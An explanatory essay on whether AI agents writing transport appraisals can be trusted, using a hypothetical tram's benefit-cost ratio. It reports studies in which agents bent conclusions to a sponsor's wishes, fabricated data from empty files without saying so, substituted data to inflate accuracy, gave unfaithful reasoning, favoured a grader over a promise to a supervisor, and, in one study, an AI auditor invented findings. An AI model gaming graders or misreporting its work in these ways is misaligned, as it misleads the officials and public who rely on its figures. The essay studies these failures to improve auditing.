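| Claude Code | Neutral | 18.7% | 2 of 20 |
| Claude Code | Select supportive results | 26.0% | 18 of 20 |
| Codex | Neutral | 23.4% | 3 of 20 |
| Codex | Select supportive results | 24.7% | 5 of 20 |

Claude Code's estimates barely changed, and its conclusions almost completely reversed. Anyone who checked only its calculations would have found little wrong.

The reversal mostly came from plans that didn't set a rule for what would count as support. Under the neutral brief, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans set one in advance, for example that at least four of six estimates had to be negative and significant. Under the other brief, eight of 20 did. At least ten of the 12 runs without a rule under that brief ended in support, compared with two of nine under the neutral brief. In one run, the agent acknowledged that the conclusion depended on which summary figure it used, then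 used a looser count of results instead of the overall test in its plan.

Codex looks much more resistant, but the share of its estimates that contradicted the hypothesis fell from 15.8% to 5.0%. Alizadeh and colleagues take this as a sign that the instruction did not steer its methods. However, someone looking for support would want fewer contrary results. The drop is not reassuring, though it may be due to chance because the uncertainty ranges overlap.

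Human teams' conclusions also followed only partly from their estimates. Among the 73 original teams, the share of supportive results explained only about a third of the variation in their conclusions. Nobody told those teams to find support, so the experiment can't show whether people would have followed that instruction as readily as Claude Code did.

Allen and Peterson found that estimates changed, while Alizadeh and colleagues found that they did not. The two studies used different models, tasks and measurements. Alizadeh and colleagues examined every estimate an agent produced, while Allen and Peterson examined the overall figure in the model's answer. An agent can produce 53 unbiased estimates and still be biased in choosing which one to report as the headline figure. An appraisal has a headline BCR, so on this point it is more like Allen and Peterson's hospital experiment.

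### What newer models have changed

A stated belief had no detectable effect on the estimates of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are newer than the models in the other two experiments with tables or measurements above. This is encouraging, but it does not establish a trend. Within Allen and Peterson's sample, newer models were more accurate but also moved more under pressure. The studies also used different tasks as well as different models, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer models since.

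Developers' claims to have reduced sycophancy are hard to apply to appraisals, because researchers use the word for many behaviours. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts, 94% of whom considered sycophancy a significant problem in current systems. They note that OpenAI reported changes to reduce it in GPT-5, but that a test using requests for personal advice still found a good deal of it. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model on a test of whether models give in when users dispute a fact, and the least sycophantic on the advice test.

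Of the 70 papers, 44 covered open agreement with a user's mistaken claim, such as a wrong answer to a sum. Only 16 covered framing, selective evidence or omission that favours the user's opinion. Sycophancy in an appraisal would probably be of the second kind. The agent is more likely to describe the congestion at length and leave the poor sensitivity test in an annex than to agree with a mistaken claim by the council that the tram's BCR is 2. A model could do this and still score very well on the usual sycophancy tests.

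### From hypothesis tests to a benefit-cost ratio

None of these experiments used an appraisal, so applying their results to the tram is an inference. The inference is fairly strong for obedience, because agents changed their methods or conclusions when researchers told them to, across several datasets and models, and nothing about a tram suggests they would act differently. The evidence for sycophancy is more mixed. Results shifted clearly in the hospital data, but the belief had little or no effect in the immigration study.

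The problem could be smaller or larger in appraisals than in these tests. British rules fix the discount rate, the value of time and many other choices that the experiments left open, so an agent that quietly used a 2% rate for the tram would be easy to catch. The Department's bands also define in advance which ratios count as "low" or "medium", much like the decision rules that Claude Code sometimes left out.

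An appraisal has more adjustable inputs than a test of one hypothesis, and many of them are guesses about the future. In the hospital experiment, a careful model could recover the answer from the data. There is no data on how many people will ride a tram in 2050, so evidence constrains an agent's forecast less. Fixing the question helps less than one might expect, since Bertran and colleagues fixed theirs and the results still varied.

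In the base case, the tram's BCR of 1.5 assumes that it saves passengers ten minutes compared with the bus. If the agent assumes lighter future traffic and a saving of nine minutes, the BCR is about 1.35, while heavier traffic and a saving of 11 minutes give about 1.64. All three figures could be reasonable. A hopeful note could therefore move the scheme from the "low" band to the "medium" one by influencing this judgement alone.

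The evidence suggests that an explicit order from the sponsor is the largest risk, a note like "we need this approved" is the next largest, and a polite expression of hope is the smallest and the hardest to detect.

### What the minister reads

Suppose that a neutral agent would settle on nine minutes and a BCR of 1.35. Two biased drafts could follow from the council's note.

In one draft, the agent assumes 11 minutes and reports a benefit-cost ratio (BCR) of 1.64 instead of 1.35. The rest of the document is fair, and the summary accurately describes the calculation. In the other draft, the agent keeps the BCR at 1.35 and every figure is correct, but the summary is slanted. It opens by saying that the tram could return £1.64 for every pound if traffic gets worse, and the agent leaves the test in which the 14 million new trips never appear and the BCR drops to 1.0 for an annex.

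A transport minister is unlikely to open the spreadsheet and will mostly go by the value-for-money category. With the shifted number, the minister sees a "medium" label and nothing to show that it rests on two extra minutes. The shifted summary does less damage here, because officials who apply the bands would still label the scheme "low", unless the summary persuades them to raise the category for benefits that have no price.

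The shifted summary is more likely to mislead councillors, journalists and residents, who may read only the opening pages of the business case and never see the category. It is at least easier to catch, because a reader can check it against the tables in the same document, whereas challenging the 11 minutes requires some knowledge of the city's traffic.

The Green Book's move from thresholds to a "balanced judgement" also loosens the rules for interpreting a BCR. In Claude Code's runs, favourable verdicts were associated with the absence of such rules. An agent writing the tram's summary will have more freedom to decide what a BCR of 1.35 means.

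## Searching the permitted choices for a favourable ratio

A council that gets a BCR of 1.35 from a neutral agent can ask for another appraisal. It doesn't need to state a preference or break a rule, because appraisal guidance leaves analysts many choices, and different choices give different ratios. An analysis is defensible if a competent reviewer would accept every choice in it, even if other choices were possible. Specification search means trying many defensible analyses and reporting the one with the preferred result. How far it can raise a ratio depends on how much choice the guidance leaves and how many versions the sponsor can try.

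### Where the rules leave room

British and Australian guidance leave different choices open. The main British source is the Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.1 Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2026). The Australian source is the *Guide to economic appraisal* (2021) from Infrastructure Australia, the statutory body that advises Australian governments on nationally significant projects.

Analysts start with the base case. In Britain they must include other developments and transport improvements that they judge near certain or "more than likely". If some other improvement would clearly be needed without the scheme, they put it and its cost in the base case only. Infrastructure Australia prefers a base case limited to projects that governments have committed to and funded, but accepts that some states include everything in their long-term plans. Including a planned project would raise the tram's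 estimated benefits if the project feeds it passengers and lower them if the project competes with it.

The sponsor also chooses which alternatives to compare its project with. Infrastructure Australia recommends detailed appraisal of at least two options besides the base case, but notes that doing this for a long list is expensive and slow. Analysts therefore discard most options using rough figures, and a sponsor that keeps only weak alternatives makes its preferred option look better without changing that option's BCR. Analysts also decide how large an area to model, which affects how much congestion and how many new trips the appraisal counts.

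Transport models cover only a few future years, so analysts have to extrapolate benefits after the last one. The Department for Transport says that these benefits should not grow faster than the modelled years imply. If analysts assume any growth after the last modelled year, they should also show a test that assumes no growth.

Induced traffic, meaning trips that would not happen without the project, can raise or lower a ratio. New passengers usually add to the benefits of public transport, as the tram's 14 million new trips do. On major roads, extra cars use up the new capacity and slow everyone down. Infrastructure Australia found from past road proposals that accounting for induced traffic can cut benefits by around 25%, which would reduce a BCR of 2 to 1.5.

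The two countries also differ on how long to count benefits. British analysts use 60 years from opening for most schemes and may show up to 100 years only as a separate test. Australian national guidance suggests 30 years for roads and 50 for rail, and several states prefer about 30 years plus a residual value, an allowance for what the asset is still worth at the end. Britain's Department for Transport rules out residual values for schemes that can last indefinitely with maintenance and are appraised over 60 years.

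Both sets of guidance exclude wider economic benefits from the main result but let analysts report them separately. One such benefit is that firms become more productive when more workers can reach them. Analysts also choose which past projects count as similar to theirs, and so how much to add for optimism bias.

The table changes one choice at a time in the tram's appraisal. The sizes are invented, and the discount rate stays at 3%.

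| Change to the tram's appraisal | BCR |
|---|---|
| No change | 1.50 |
| The base case includes a £100m bus lane that makes buses two minutes faster | 1.33 |
| Benefits grow by 0.5% a year for 20 years, then stay level | 1.60 |
| Benefits grow by 0.5% a year for all 60 years | 1.67 |
| Analysts count benefits for 100 years | 1.71 |
| Analysts count benefits for 30 years, with no residual value | 1.06 |
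| Analysts count benefits for 30 years, plus half the construction cost as residual value | 1.26 |
| Wider economic benefits add 15% | 1.72 |
| Analysts add 20% to costs for optimism bias | 1.25 |

British rules would keep the 100-year, 30-year and wider-benefit versions out of the headline figure, so a British council has fewer ways to move its ratio than an Australian one. But the effects of the remaining choices still compound. A competent reviewer could accept a BCR of 1.83, which assumes that the tram saves 11 minutes instead of ten and benefits grow by 0.5% a year, or a BCR of 1.12, which assumes that it saves nine minutes, benefits do not grow and costs include 20% for optimism bias.

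### Two railways in Melbourne

An audit in the Australian state of Victoria, *Quality of Major Transport Infrastructure Project Business Cases* (Victorian Auditor-General's Office, 2022), shows how far such choices can change a real ratio. The state is building the first part of the Suburban Rail Loop, a planned 90 km railway around Melbourne. The business case for the eastern and northern sections highlighted BCRs between 1.0 and 1.7, but the BCR was 0.51 under the state treasury's guidance. For Melbourne Airport Rail, the business case showed 1.1 to 1.3, compared with 0.48 under the guidance.

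Most of the difference arose because the agencies discounted at 4% instead of the recommended 7%, and counted wider economic benefits and other non-standard benefits in the headline result. For the tram, raising the discount rate from 4% to 7% is enough to lower the BCR from 1.22 to 0.76.

The agencies did not accept the criticism. They said the Loop would reshape the city over generations and that judging it by standard guidance was inappropriate and misleading. The business case argued that a 7% discount rate would make much of the benefit to later generations almost worthless. The auditors replied that a discount rate reflects how people value the present against the future, so a project's long life doesn't justify a lower rate.

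The agencies have a point about the discount rate itself. *CBA Guidelines Update* (Leventis and Collins, 2023) describes how neighbouring New South Wales cut its central rate from 7% to 5%. The Department for Transport's guidance of May 2026 used 3.5% for the first 30 years, and HM Treasury has since cut that rate to 3%. There is therefore no more reason to accept a ratio of 0.51 as the true one than to accept a ratio calculated at 4%.

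The agencies' omissions are harder to defend. Their business case gave no results at other discount rates, although the transport department's standard approach requires results at both 4% and 7%. Its probability-based range did not account for variation in passenger numbers. Reviewers inside government noticed the unusual discount rate and the wider benefits but made no recommendation about either. Victoria's Parliamentary Budget Office later estimated that the first two stages would produce 60 to 70 cents in benefits for every dollar of cost, Hales reported for the news agency AAP in *Suburban Rail Loop not value for money*.

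The construction cost has so far changed the ratio much less than the choices in the business case have. The Victorian Auditor-General's Office's *Delivering the Suburban Rail Loop* (2026) puts the likely cost of the eastern section at A$36.1 billion, about 5% above its budget of A$34.4 billion. About nine years of work remain, so the overrun could grow, but it would have to be far larger to have the same effect as those choices.

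### What repetition does to the tram

Suppose that the defensible analyses of the tram have BCRs that average 1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The council runs n of them and submits the highest. On average, it will submit

1.5 + 0.2 × e(n)

where e(n) is the mean of the highest of n normal draws, as in the ministry's contest between projects.

| Analyses run | e(n) | Average BCR of the best one | Chance that the best one is above 2 |
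|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.50 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.81 | 6% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.00 | 46% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.15 | 99.8% |

If the council runs 100 analyses, it has nearly an even chance of getting a "high" value-for-money label for a tram that the typical analysis puts on the line between "low" and "medium". The ministry tends to get a better project by choosing from a longer list, but running more analyses only gives the council a higher ratio for the same tram.

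A council can also stop running analyses as soon as one gives the band it wants. Half of the defensible analyses give a BCR above 1.5, so the council would need two tries on average to reach the "medium" band. It would need about 160 to reach the "high" band.

The table assumes that the runs are independent, so it probably overstates the ratio a searcher would find. In a pilot for *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), a paper on checking research with AI agents, extra analysts produced different analyses, but much of the extra computation went to rediscovering the same choices. If 100 runs contain only 20 distinct analyses, the highest ratio averages 1.87 instead of 2.00.

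The assumption of a normal distribution matters most for the last rows of the table, which depend on rare extremes. If guidance leaves only a handful of choices with two or three settings each, the ratio has a ceiling that more runs will not raise. But the effects of the choices multiply together, which tends to stretch the upper end of the range. With a lognormal distribution that has the same mean and standard deviation, the best ratio averages 2.08 in 100 runs and 2.29 in 1,000.

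The standard deviation of 0.2 is also an assumption. The gain is proportional to it, so at 0.1 the best of 100 would average only 1.75. Finding the real figure for a particular scheme would require running many analyses of it and recording all the results, as researchers have done for other kinds of question.

### The garden of forking paths

The most thorough experiment is in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026). The title adapts statisticians' phrase for the many decisions between a dataset and a conclusion. The researchers chose four questions on which published studies disagree: whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, whether coffee affects health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight.

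For each question, they wrote two short descriptions of researchers with opposite beliefs, such as that coffee is good or bad for people. They gave each agent one description, the same data and the same instruction to analyse it rigorously, without asking for any particular result. The agents used Anthropic's Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6.

In each of ten rounds, an agent fitted ten statistical models, looked at the results and decided what to try next. It then chose one of its 100 models as its finding. With 20 agents for each belief on each question, the experiment produced 160 reports.

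A different AI system, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, then looked for methodological errors serious enough to make a result untrustworthy. It passed 137 of the 160 reports, or 86%. The researchers also gave 40 reports to human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics, with three reviewers for each, and did not tell them that an AI had written the reports. At least two of the three reviewers passed 31 of the 40, or 78%. The human reviewers often disagreed, and on average each passed only 69%, so whether an analysis counts as defensible depends partly on who reads it. They judged a short summary of the method, as readers of a published paper would, rather than the full record.

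Even among the reports that passed the AI review, agents with opposite beliefs reached systematically different results on all four questions. On immigration, the researchers compared the agents with 42 human teams that had analysed the same data and whose views were on record. The average estimates of pro- and anti-immigration teams differed by 0.028 for humans and 0.020 for agents. The study's figure of 72% is the agents' gap as a share of the human gap.

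According to the records of each round, agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round, then drifted apart as they decided what to try next. When two agents found about the same small negative effect of immigration, the anti-immigration agent took it as evidence, while the pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries were distorting the estimate and added controls. Both responses are reasonable. The gap widened again when the agents picked which of their 100 models to report.

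The researchers also shuffled the immigration figures between countries and years, so that they had no real connection with people's attitudes. Agents with opposite beliefs still reported different effects, but the gap shrank to 0.008. This part of the gap can only have come from the agents' choices.

These results seem to conflict with those of Alizadeh and colleagues, who found that a stated belief barely changed newer agents' estimates on a similar question. Different set-ups may explain the conflict. Alizadeh and colleagues compared believing agents with neutral ones and averaged every estimate, while Miao and colleagues compared agents with opposite beliefs after ten rounds of searching. If the extra rounds caused the difference, an agent allowed to try many alternatives is a greater risk than one that analyses the tram once. But the experiments also used different models, and neither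 tested whether the extra rounds were the cause.

### The m-value

Miao and colleagues used the same records to measure how unusual a reported result is. They added neutral agents for the immigration question, collected more than 6,000 models that the agents fitted, and kept the 4,392 that passed review. Some models estimated that immigration raises support for the welfare state, but 71% estimated that it lowers support. The choice of immigration measure mattered most. Analyses that used the total number of immigrants in a country were much more likely to produce a negative effect, and those that used new arrivals were more likely to produce a positive one.

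They then defined the m-value. It is the probability that a defensible analysis path would give a result at least as extreme as the one reported. If t is the reported result, then

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result of t or less) and (share with a result of t or more)

The doubling counts extremes in both directions, as ordinary two-sided significance tests do. A p-value measures how surprising a result would be if someone collected new data and analysed it in the same way, while the m-value concerns what would happen if someone else analysed the same data. The m-value suits a BCR quite well, because much of the uncertainty in an appraisal comes from choices and forecasts rather than random sampling.

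Suppose the council reports a BCR of 1.9 for the tram. In the invented distribution, 2.3% of defensible analyses give 1.9 or more, so m is about 0.046. An honest analyst who ran one analysis would get an m-value below 0.05 about one time in 20, so a low value on one scheme doesn't prove that the analyst searched for a favourable ratio. A consultancy whose appraisals often had m-values below 0.05 would need to explain the pattern.

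The study's other headline figure, 13.5%, is the share of the human researchers' 897 reported results on the immigration question that had an m-value below 0.05. Random choice would produce 5%. Among statistically significant results, the share was 40% for the human researchers and 16.7% for the agents. The study's researchers take this as a sign that the human researchers reported their results selectively.

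Some of the excess may have another cause. About 20% of the human results used types of method that the agents had never tried, and these results could look extreme merely because the comparison lacked those methods. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), a paper on mapping agents' choices, the agents in this study varied their analyses in seven ways that the researchers had fixed in advance. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents more general instructions, about a third of the 1,120 items they recovered did not fit their fixed list of choices.

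The m-value also depends on which agents produce the comparison, though rebuilding the comparison with Codex gave very similar rankings and 93% agreement on which human results fell below 0.05. An m-value cannot detect an error that every analysis shares. If all the analyses of the tram start from the council's forecast of 14 million new trips, a BCR of 1.5 will be in the middle of the distribution and have a reassuring m-value, even if half of those trips never happen.

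### Who does the searching

A search can leave very different traces, depending on who carries it out.

The sponsor may search alone, using honest agents. The council could run 100 neutral appraisals, submit the one with the highest BCR and delete the rest. The submitted appraisal would contain no bad instruction or biased step, and the agent that wrote it could truthfully report that it ran one analysis. The council may not think of this as cheating. Officials can even search without meaning to, if they look hard for mistakes whenever the BCR is low, rerun the appraisal after each correction and stop when the BCR is high.

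Alternatively, the sponsor gives the agent a written instruction to raise the BCR, and the agent tries the alternatives within a single run. Experiments have shown that agents often comply with such instructions, and Meta's experience suggests that ordinary users give them. Meta's staff test product changes by showing each version to a random group of users, and an AI agent helps them retrieve and check the results. Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026), in *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale*, report that in some sessions the agent recommended dubious techniques, such as removing data from unfavourable days.

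Some users asked whether any seven-day period had a statistically significant result. Others named a date that prevented one and asked for a valid reason to remove it. Such requests occasionally worked, though the paper doesn't report how often. Meta has since begun to audit completed sessions for them. This evidence usefully supplements the laboratory studies because it comes from people doing their normal jobs.

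Meta's agent also does none of the arithmetic. Fixed code calculates every figure it reports, much as an official spreadsheet might calculate a BCR. This protects against arithmetic errors, but someone could still choose which days to include.

The most worrying possibility is that a model searches for a favourable ratio without being asked. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the results, and training strengthens whatever scored well. If a grader gave higher marks to appraisals that won funding, a model could learn to favour high benefit-cost ratios, and this would not appear in any brief or message.

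Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, looked for a general form of this habit (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). The habit is hard to see because a model that pursues a high score behaves the same as one that pursues what its developer intended, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

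The researchers therefore made the two conflict. They trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set stated the reverse. Both copies then did a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The models were snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capability and included no safety training.

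| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed preference moved the earlier snapshot by 16 percentage points and the later one by 78. On 14 coding tests, the models also sided with the grader more often as training went on, although the strength of the trend varied by test.

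This applies only partly to appraisals. The snapshots lacked the safety training that developers normally add, though the researchers doubt that standard methods would be enough to remove the habit. The researchers planted the beliefs deliberately and did not test whether a model comes to believe that graders like high BCRs. Without that belief, a model optimising for a good score might produce a careful appraisal instead.

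The researchers think that a model may try to please the user in ordinary chat but reason about graders when a task resembles its training exercises. A long tram appraisal with spreadsheets and code looks more like an exercise than a chat. The researchers also count a monitor that checks a model's work after release as a grader. If ministries start to screen business cases with AI, an agent that writes appraisals might tailor them to pass the screening. This is speculation, but the tailoring would be hard to catch because the sponsor would not know about it.

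### Consultants already do this

The obvious objection is that none of this is new. Club Troppo's *The Melbourne Suburban Rail Loop's fragile business case* (2021) attributes the Suburban Rail Loop's ratios to the consultancy KPMG, which calculated them at a 4% discount rate before AI agents could do such work. The 13.5% in the Garden study also comes from human researchers. Anyone with a spreadsheet can change the growth rate or the optimism-bias adjustment in seconds.

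The objection is right about motive and partly right about method, but AI changes how much a search costs and who can run one. In the Garden study, an agent took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68 to fit 100 models and write up its choice. An appraisal is a bigger job, but even if each one cost 100 times as much, 100 complete appraisals of the tram would come to about $17,000, for a project that costs £1,000m.

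AI agents save time mostly on justifying the assumptions. A spreadsheet can find the combination of assumptions with the highest BCR, but somebody then has to explain why each assumption is reasonable, and an agent can write that explanation for every version. An agent cannot make a large transport model run faster, so choices that need a new model run, such as the size of the study area, will stay slow to search for now.

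People also slow a search in ways that have little to do with price. A consultant who has to produce a fortieth version of the same appraisal can tell that someone is searching for a favourable ratio. She may object, worry about her firm's reputation, or at least send an invoice that an auditor can find later. An agent in a new session usually has no record of the previous 39 versions. Daley and colleagues describe the same change at Meta, where analysts' time used to limit such searches and no longer does.

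Agents may also go further than people when they search. In the Garden study, the gap between agents with opposite beliefs was smaller than the human gap in effect size but nearly nine times larger in statistical significance.

Easy searching would also change how sponsors compete. Suppose a rival council has a better tram, whose defensible analyses give an average BCR of 1.8, and submits a single honest analysis. The first council's best of 100 averages 2.00 and will usually win, which gives the rival a good reason to search next time. If every council ran 100 analyses, and their ratios varied as much as those for the first council's tram, submitted BCRs would rise by about 0.5 on average, enough to move the typical "medium" scheme into the "high" band.

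## Whether an AI-written appraisal can be audited

If a council searches through 100 AI-written appraisals of its tram, it sends the ministry only one. The ministry's reviewers must judge from that document and any attachments whether to believe the benefit-cost ratio. They need to recompute the figures, trace each input to a source, check whether the stated reasoning produced the result, and know who is responsible for mistakes.

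| What the reviewer wants | If a consultant wrote the tram appraisal | If an AI agent wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| To recompute the BCR of 1.5 | Needs the firm's spreadsheet | Needs the agent's code |
| To trace the 14 million new trips | Can ask whoever chose the figure | Can search the agent's records for the file or page it came from |
| To learn why the tram saves ten minutes | Can ask, and gets the consultant's recollection | Can read the agent's working notes, which may omit what really influenced it |
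| To hold someone responsible | The firm and the people who signed | Whoever used the agent |

An AI agent's software can save an analysis log, a complete record of the agent's instructions, steps, code, data and discarded runs. Consultants leave no comparable record, because they try out ideas in meetings and overwrite old spreadsheets. An AI-written appraisal could therefore be easier to audit than a human one, but only if the council has to hand over the log of every run.

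### Recomputing the figures

Anyone with a spreadsheet can check the discounting behind the tram's BCR. With the agent's code, a reviewer can also change the time saving from ten minutes to nine and see the BCR fall to 1.35.

Running the agent again is a less useful check. A language model's answers vary, so the same brief may give a benefit-cost ratio of 1.35 on one run and 1.64 on the next, and after a few years the model may no longer be available. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) had to replace part of a system they were testing because Anthropic had retired the model it used. By the time a tram line opens, a reviewer could probably still rerun the code that produced its appraisal, but not the agent.

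The passenger forecast is hard to recompute whether a person or an AI wrote the appraisal, because it usually comes from a large transport model that few people can run. Correct arithmetic is also limited reassurance, because an auditor can reproduce a BCR of 1.64 exactly even if the 11-minute figure used to calculate it is wrong.

### Tracing the inputs

Deloitte charged the Australian government A$440,000 for a 2025 report reviewing the system that penalises welfare recipients. According to Newsday (2025), the report contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment and references to academic papers that do not exist. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed the errors after the government had published the report. The client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, emailed Deloitte asking for answers by the end of the day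 because a journalist had been in touch.

Deloitte refunded just over A$97,000 and issued a corrected version that disclosed its use of a language model, according to CFO Dive. The refund was about 22% of the fee. Fortune (2025) quoted Deloitte as saying that the corrections did not affect the findings or recommendations. Even if that is true, the findings must have rested on something other than the removed sources, and a reader could not tell what. A month later Fortune reported a similar problem in a million-dollar Deloitte report for a government in Canada.

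A reviewer with an agent's log could quickly catch invented references. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026), a paper on AI agents in the earth sciences, describes a literature review in which seven of the 21 references had never appeared in the agent's search results. The developers now compare every reference with the sources the agent retrieved. Nobody can run this check on a consultant, because nobody has a record of what the consultant read. The paper also reports an agent that gave an inland city's distance from the coast as about 392 kilometres. The figure was roughly right but did not come from the agent's data. An appraisal could contain many such numbers, and a reader would have no reason to check the plausible ones.

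Invented data is more serious. Luo and colleagues tested Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2, two systems that design experiments, run them and write the paper. They gave both a made-up classification puzzle with 20% or 30% of the test examples mislabelled, so no honest method should have scored much above 80% or 70%. In four of its 20 runs, AI Scientist v2 reported accuracy of 97% or more. It had sometimes used only part of the data, or data it had generated itself, and did not always say so in the paper. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs and disclosed neither. One of these substitutions was described in its log as a way to work faster.

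The study drew wide attention in May 2026, when *Science* reported on a conference talk by Shah (Library Learning Space, 2026). NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* reported that he called the behaviour unacceptable in research. It also quoted a developer of each system, and both accepted that people should check what these tools produce. The paper is milder than the headlines. Luo and colleagues found no sign that the systems trained on the test data or deliberately chose flattering measures of accuracy. The systems also ran on models that are now old.

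*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) tested more recent models on a harder dilemma, using 33 tasks that an agent could not complete honestly. The only right answer was to stop and explain why. In three tasks the data file was empty, and all seven models generated data for all three, although some disclosed it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given a file of machine readings with column headings but no rows. It reported loading 2,400 rows and wrote a maintenance schedule for equipment that did not appear in the file. When the researchers removed the pressure to finish from the instructions, undisclosed fabrication fell from 20.6% to 3.2%, but the models generated data just as often.

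For the tram, the equivalent would be a file of bus counts that the council forgot to fill in. A consultant would almost certainly call the council about it, but an agent might make up a figure, such as 20 million trips a year, and continue with the appraisal.

These tasks were traps, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two research projects in which reviewers went through the agents' work and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. Seven of the 11 people who answered the researchers' survey had expected cherry-picking. Two projects are a small sample, but they are useful evidence against the idea that agents routinely invent their results.

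### Real numbers from the wrong run

Unsupported numbers in AI-written reports may more often be real results used in the wrong place than inventions. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined a public test in which nine agents each wrote papers on 15 research problems. An AI judge passed only 21 of the 135 papers for integrity. The researchers then checked 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's own files, but came from a different experiment, measure or run from the one reported.

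An appraisal agent could easily misattribute a number in the same way. Suppose it tests the tram with time savings of nine, ten and 11 minutes, gets BCRs of 1.35, 1.50 and 1.64, and reports 1.64 as the result for ten minutes. A reviewer who searches the files for 1.64 will find it. In the study, a search of this kind accepted 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter check that uses no AI. It compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels attached to that number in the files, and gives the match a score. It then repeats the comparison with up to ten slightly altered numbers, such as 1.62 and 1.66, and calculates

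p = (1 + altered numbers that score at least as well) ÷ (1 + altered numbers tried)

The check certifies a number only if the match is good enough and p is 0.1 or less. With ten altered numbers, the real one has to match better than all of them, which gives a p of 1 ÷ 11, or about 0.09. Human annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 numbers it certified.

The method certified only about a quarter of the numbers, and most of the rest were also sound, so a reviewer should treat an uncertified number as one that still needs checking. The method also needs the agent's result files, so a ministry that accepts only the finished document cannot use it.

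### Whether the stated reasoning matches the work

Many models write out their working, called the chain of thought, before they answer. A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what actually led to the answer. An unfaithful one could describe a careful choice of ten minutes when the real influence was the council's note.

Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 open models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. In 10,506 cases, the model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Young then searched the reasoning and final answer for words connected with the hint.

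| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and final answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The models mentioned the hint in their final answers in about a third of the cases, and in their reasoning in almost nine out of ten. This is a strong argument for giving reviewers the reasoning log as well as the appraisal. The models were most open about the professor's opinion, the hint that most resembles a sponsor's wishes. They left it out of both their reasoning and their final answers in only 2.4% of the cases it influenced.

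However, Young counted words, and a model can mention a professor without disclosing that the professor's opinion determined its answer. Measured faithfulness also depends heavily on the scoring method. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that one method classified 69.7% of models' reasoning as faithful, while another classified 82.6% as faithful.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured whether explanations are useful. They asked 18 models for decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and for the reasons. Other models then predicted what the first model would decide in a slightly different case, with and without its explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

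gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of prediction errors that an explanation removes, so raising accuracy from 70% to 79% is a gain of 0.3. The models scored between 0.11 and 0.37, so their explanations helped but left most of the errors. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that every predictor got the next case wrong after reading them. For example, GPT-5.2 justified letting a car run over four men by a principle of not intervening, then intervened when the researchers swapped the sexes of the pedestrians.

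A reviewer could apply this test to the tram appraisal by supplying heavier traffic figures. If the agent explained that it used a nine-minute saving because traffic is light, it should now choose a larger one.

Buyers can't easily compare models on the faithfulness of their written reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Developers also often show users only a summary of the reasoning, so a council's log may not contain the full text.

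An agent's actions are usually better evidence than its explanation of them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a case study in which transcripts showed that agents had run many near-identical experiments and submitted the best result, with little or no disclosure. A consultant's explanation can be just as unreliable, and there is no transcript to check it against.

### AI that reviews AI

Reading a full log takes a long time, so it is tempting to give the job to another AI system. Scout, a tool that the National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority (NISTA) was still testing in July 2026, works on project documents. It ranks its findings so that assessors are not overwhelmed, and links each one to a page. NISTA justifies the tool partly by citing the 89% of major projects that were rated amber or red for on-time delivery in 2023. This is weak evidence, since projects run late for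 many reasons besides slow reviews.

Luo and colleagues tested how much an AI reviewer can learn from the finished document. They assembled research projects, half of them with a known flaw, and asked a Google model to find the flaws. The model was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. Scout has a different job, and newer models would probably do better, but the experiment suggests that a tool that reads only business cases will miss flaws in how an agent produced them.

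Even in the better result, with logs and code, the reviewer flagged 30% of the sound projects along with 78% of the flawed ones. If ten of every 100 appraisals had a serious flaw, the reviewer would flag about eight of them and 27 of the 90 sound ones. Fewer than one flag in four would be right, and officials might soon stop reading them.

An AI reviewer can also invent findings. *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) describes a language model that had to find absurd statements planted in a set of documents. When given more documents than it could handle, it invented absurd statements of its own. NISTA's review teams work through large bundles, so Scout's page links are important. An assessor can use them to catch invented findings, but not problems that Scout overlooks.

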